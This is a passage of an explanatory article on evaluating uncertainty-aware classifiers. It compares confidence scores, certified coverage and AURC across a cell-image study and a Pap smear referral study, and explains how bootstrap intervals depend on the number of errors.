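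The benefit of softmax's better AUROC_f depends on how many images people can review. A team that reviews half of them would let through 8 errors with softmax and 34 with the three-signal score. For a team that reviews 10%, the difference is only three errors out of more than 280.

Certified coverage is the share of test images accepted at a threshold whose true risk is very probably below the limit. Gogulapati used held-out images to calculate upper bounds on the risk for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once. To certify a 5% risk, a threshold therefore has to accept at least 171 held-out images without an error, whereas a single threshold fixed in advance would need only 59. With 250 held-out images, a softmax threshold accepted 178 without an error and passed. Certified coverage thus depends on the size of the held-out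 set and the number of combinations as well as on the score. Gogulapati also certified a 10% risk, but that is a weak test for a classifier whose overall error rate is 7.1%.

The paper also reports an accuracy of 92.9%, a class NLL of 0.379, a class Brier score of 0.120 and an ECE of 0.049. These metrics evaluate the classifier and its softmax probabilities, so they can't show which of the five scores is best.

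Gogulapati also calculated the Brier score on correctness for the two regressions. Adding the distance barely changed it, from 0.0533 to 0.0535, but lowered AUROC_f from 0.924 to 0.881. Someone choosing by the Brier score would have thought the distance harmless. The paper doesn't report this score for softmax, so readers can't tell whether either regression would give a clinician better probabilities than softmax does. It also doesn't report results from repeated training, which would show whether the ordering holds for other networks.

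### What the Pap smear numbers measure

The second paper is closer to the referral case. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) classified 917 images of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal. They compared Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, with an ensemble that averages Swin-Tiny's probabilities with those of a second small transformer. They split the images into five folds and tested each fold with networks trained on the other four.

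| Measure | Swin-Tiny | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Class AUROC | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| AURC × 1,000 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Coverage reached before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal cells called normal | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells called abnormal | 21 | 11 |

Albzour and Lam conclude that averaging improved the ranking and made calibration worse. The evidence for better ranking is stronger, because the ensemble had the lower AURC in all five folds but the higher ECE in only four. If neither system were better calibrated, one of the two would still have the higher ECE in at least four folds 37.5% of the time.

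The paper reports AUROC on the class labels but not AUROC_f, which would show how much of the gain in AURC comes from ranking and how much from the ensemble's slightly higher accuracy.

Its AURC values are also hard to compare with other papers' values because Albzour and Lam, as they state, rescale the area slightly. Other implementations differ more. Jaeger and colleagues found one where the risk falls to zero below the lowest coverage on the curve, which favours methods that give many predictions the same top score.

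For a screening clinic, the most important omission is the number of abnormal cells that would pass without review at a realistic capacity. AURC counts both kinds of error equally, but a missed abnormality is more serious than a false alarm. Without any referral, the ensemble misses four more abnormal cells than Swin-Tiny and raises ten fewer false alarms, so Swin-Tiny is the better choice if a miss is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Albzour and Lam suggest that the next step is a risk-coverage curve based on the clinical consequences of errors. Traub and colleagues' generalized risk already allows this because it accepts any measure of error.

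The difference in missed cells could easily be chance. The evidence against the ensemble would be strongest if it missed the same ten cells as Swin-Tiny and four others. Even then, if the two systems were equally good, all four differences would favor the same system one time in eight. The mix of cells is also unrealistic, as Albzour and Lam point out, because about 74% of the images show abnormal cells, whereas most screening samples are normal.

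### Why precision depends on the number of errors

A large test set can still give an imprecise estimate of AUROC_f if it contains few errors. AUROC_f is an average over the errors, so extra correct predictions make each error's contribution more precise but don't add errors to the average.

The bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by treating the test set as a stand-in for the population.

1. Freeze the classifier and the confidence functions. For every test case, save each score and whether the prediction was right.
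2. Draw as many cases as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the metric for every method on this same sample, and the difference between each pair of methods.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times.
5. Sort the differences and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% interval.

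If the test set has several images of each patient, it is better to draw patients than images, because errors on images of the same patient tend to occur together.

For example, suppose a model makes ten errors. 95% of its correct predictions score higher than each of eight errors, but only 20% score higher than each of the other two. AUROC_f is 0.80. The table gives approximate bootstrap intervals for this result. The last row keeps the same proportions of the two kinds of error.

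| Test predictions | Errors | 95% interval for AUROC_f |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

Increasing the number of errors from 10 to 100 makes the interval about three times narrower, but ten times as many predictions make almost no difference if there are still only 10 errors. More accurate classifiers therefore need larger test sets. At an error rate of 2%, it takes about 5,000 labelled cases to collect 100 errors.

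Using the same sample for every method makes comparisons much more precise. In Gogulapati's experiment, the error counts at different levels of coverage suggest that softmax's AUROC_f is uncertain by about ±0.008. But softmax and entropy order the images almost identically, so their AUROC_f values rise and fall together from sample to sample. The interval for their difference runs from −0.00002 to 0.00067, which includes zero, and even the upper end is too small to matter. Adding the distance to the two-signal regression changed AUROC_f by −0.042, with an interval from −0.049 to −0.035. With 25 errors instead of 708, that interval would be about five times as wide and would only just exclude zero.

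Risk at a fixed coverage can depend on even fewer errors. Softmax's risk at 50% coverage is 0.16% (eight errors in 5,000 accepted images), with a 95% interval of about 0.07% to 0.32%. In the Pap smear study, each fold contains five or six errors on average, so the AURC for a single fold is very imprecise.

The coverage reached before the first error is even less stable, because it depends on one image. Swin-Tiny's 18.3% is determined by the most confident of its 31 errors. About 37% of bootstrap samples would leave that image out, and the coverage would then extend to the next error. The published figure would change in the same way if the image turned out to have the wrong label.

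The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases, so a comparison of training methods also needs repeated training. It works poorly for ECE, because resampling adds chance differences between confidence and accuracy, which push most of the resampled values above the original. Comparing the observed ECE with a simulated noise floor works better.
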